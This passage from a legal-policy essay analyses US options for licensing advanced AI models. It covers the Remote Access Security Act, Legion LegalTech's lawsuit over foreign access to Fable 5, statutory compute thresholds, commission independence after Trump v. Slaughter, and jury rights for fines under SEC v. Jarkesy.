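Congress was already considering whether to give BIS this authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369–22 in January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. It would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology if that use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee.

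When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version, McCormick's office acknowledged in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that the 2018 law doesn't explicitly address remote access. Anthropic's defenders can cite this as useful evidence that BIS lacked the power in June, but it isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to confirm a power an agency already has.

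The bill would remove much of the doubt about orders like the one in June and about BIS's November rule on renting out chips. But it wouldn't create a general license for AI. An American developer could still train a dangerous model, run it internally and sell it to American customers without BIS's permission.

Commerce also had a more orderly option in June. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category in its control list to publish a classification for models with certain technical features. Every developer would then know which models were controlled. Hoefer similarly complains that the government has the staff to test models but no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. A classification could supply that standard, but it couldn't make remote use of a model count as an export.

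### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on June 23 over an order limiting foreign access to Fable 5. Its developers in Canada had lost access to the model, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). It asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the order, arguing among other things that no existing export classification covers models that run in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*).

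No judge ruled on this. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and Sawicki (2026) reported a week later that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

Legion might have lost even if it was right about the word "export." Congress has exempted most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A challenger can still claim that an agency acted entirely outside its powers, but the Supreme Court said in a 2025 case about a nuclear waste license that such claims rarely succeed. A licensing law should therefore give developers, and probably their customers, a clear right to sue. Otherwise, the law's limits on the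 agency may be hard to enforce.

### A vague grant and a detailed one

Suppose one bill directs a new commission to "license advanced AI in the public interest" and contains little else. Suppose another lists the harms that matter, such as mass casualties and break-ins, and defines the top tier by computation and by tests of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The second bill also gives the commission 60 days to decide on a license and lists the grounds for refusing one.

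| Possible challenge | "License advanced AI in the public interest" | The detailed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Congress gave away too much power | Probably survives under current precedent, but at some risk | Survives, probably even under Gorsuch's stricter test |
| Congress never clearly granted the power | Safe for the most powerful models, doubtful for ordinary ones | Safe for systems in the defined tier |
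| The agency misread the statute | A judge decides what "advanced" means | Few important terms left to dispute |
| The agency refused without good reason | Hard to prove, since almost anything can affect the public interest | A judge can compare the refusal with the listed grounds |

A vague licensing bill has a surprisingly good precedent. In 1934 Congress told the FCC to license radio stations as the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" required, and the Supreme Court upheld that standard by 5–2 in *NBC v. United States* (1943). But the Court read the phrase in light of the rest of the law and the physical fact that stations on the same frequency drown each other out. A one-sentence AI bill would give a judge much less context for interpreting its standard.

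The vague bill would also be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Its supporters might reply that nobody can list all the harms of a general-purpose system in advance. The detailed bill could meet this objection with a clause covering other harms of similar severity, if the commission published its evidence.

### Whether the agency may move the threshold

Any numerical threshold that Congress picks will soon be out of date, but an agency can't change it without Congress's permission. The EPA tried to change thresholds in the Clean Air Act, which requires permits for sources that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the source. When the EPA applied these figures to greenhouse gases, it found that one permit program would grow from fewer than 15,000 sources to about 6 million, so it raised the greenhouse gas threshold to 100,000 tons to exempt small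 sources. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the agency had no power to rewrite the figures, even to make the program workable.

If Congress set the licensing threshold by statute at 10²⁶ operations, an AI commission could not lower it to cover a more efficient model, or raise it once thousands of harmless models had exceeded it.

Congress can let an agency decide what a law covers, even when violating that law is a crime. Federal law lets the attorney general temporarily add a new drug to the list of controlled substances to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this in *Touby v. United States* (1991) because Congress had specified what the attorney general must consider. An AI law could similarly let the commission move the threshold by up to a factor of ten after publishing test results that justify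 the change. Each change would expire in two years unless Congress extended it.

Congress might want to keep a veto over such changes. Both houses would have to pass a resolution and send it to the president, because the Supreme Court struck down a one-house veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Congress could also put a formula for the threshold in the statute, much as it ties some benefits to inflation. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years. The commission would only have to measure the rate of improvement. Developers could plan ahead, although the formula would miss the same things as any other threshold based on computation.

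### A commission the president can fire

For ninety years, Congress could make a commission fairly independent by letting the president remove its members only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire FTC commissioners at will, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed such protection.

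The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court treated writing binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing in federal court as executive powers. A commission that issued and revoked AI licenses would do most of these things, so a president could almost certainly fire its members for refusing to license a favored company. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, which a new AI commission would not share.

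So moving the Commerce Department's testing center into a commission would help less than its supporters hoped. The same problem probably affects the National Transportation Safety Board, the model for an outside reviewer of emergency orders.

The Congressional Research Service says Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present before the commission acts, or more than a bare majority to approve a decision. If a commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes, the president's party could not license or refuse a model without a vote from the other party. But the president could fire both of the other party's members and leave their seats empty, and the commission would be unable to act. No new model would then reach the market if the law required approval before release, while every new model would if the commission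 only had the power to block releases.

Congress could also create an independent office that tests models without licensing them. In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work but may not "foist those agencies upon the President" (Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Such an office could publish its findings even if the White House disliked them, which the Commerce center could not do after June. The president's appointees would still decide on the license, but they would have to explain any disagreement with the published tests.

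Federal judges are the only officials in the process whom a president clearly can't fire. That is a reason to require a judge's approval for the most disruptive orders, as Anthropic's draft does, even though getting approval takes time.

### Fines and juries

Most of the bills rely on large fines, from $1 million a day in Hawley and Blumenthal's to as much as $20 million a day in the AI Kill Switch Act. Whether an agency can impose such fines by itself depends partly on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused George Jarkesy of misleading investors in his hedge funds, and fined him and his firm $300,000 in its own proceedings. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had a right to a jury, because the charge resembled an ordinary fraud suit and the penalty was meant to punish.

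The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules. It distinguished those rules as new duties that Congress had created, unlike fraud, which courts had punished for centuries. Running a model without a license looks more like breaking a safety rule, while lying to the agency about test results looks more like fraud. A developer accused of both could claim a jury for at least part of its case.

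Congress could avoid the uncertainty by making the government sue for fines in federal court, where the developer could ask for a jury. A trial might take two years, which is too slow to stop a model that is breaking into computers now. The agency can suspend the model instead, since the right to a jury in civil cases applies much more to claims for money than to orders to stop doing something. Requiring a trial would also help protect developers after *Slaughter*. A president who can fire the commissioners can press them to seek a fine against a company that has criticized him, but the government would still have to convince a jury that the company broke the law.
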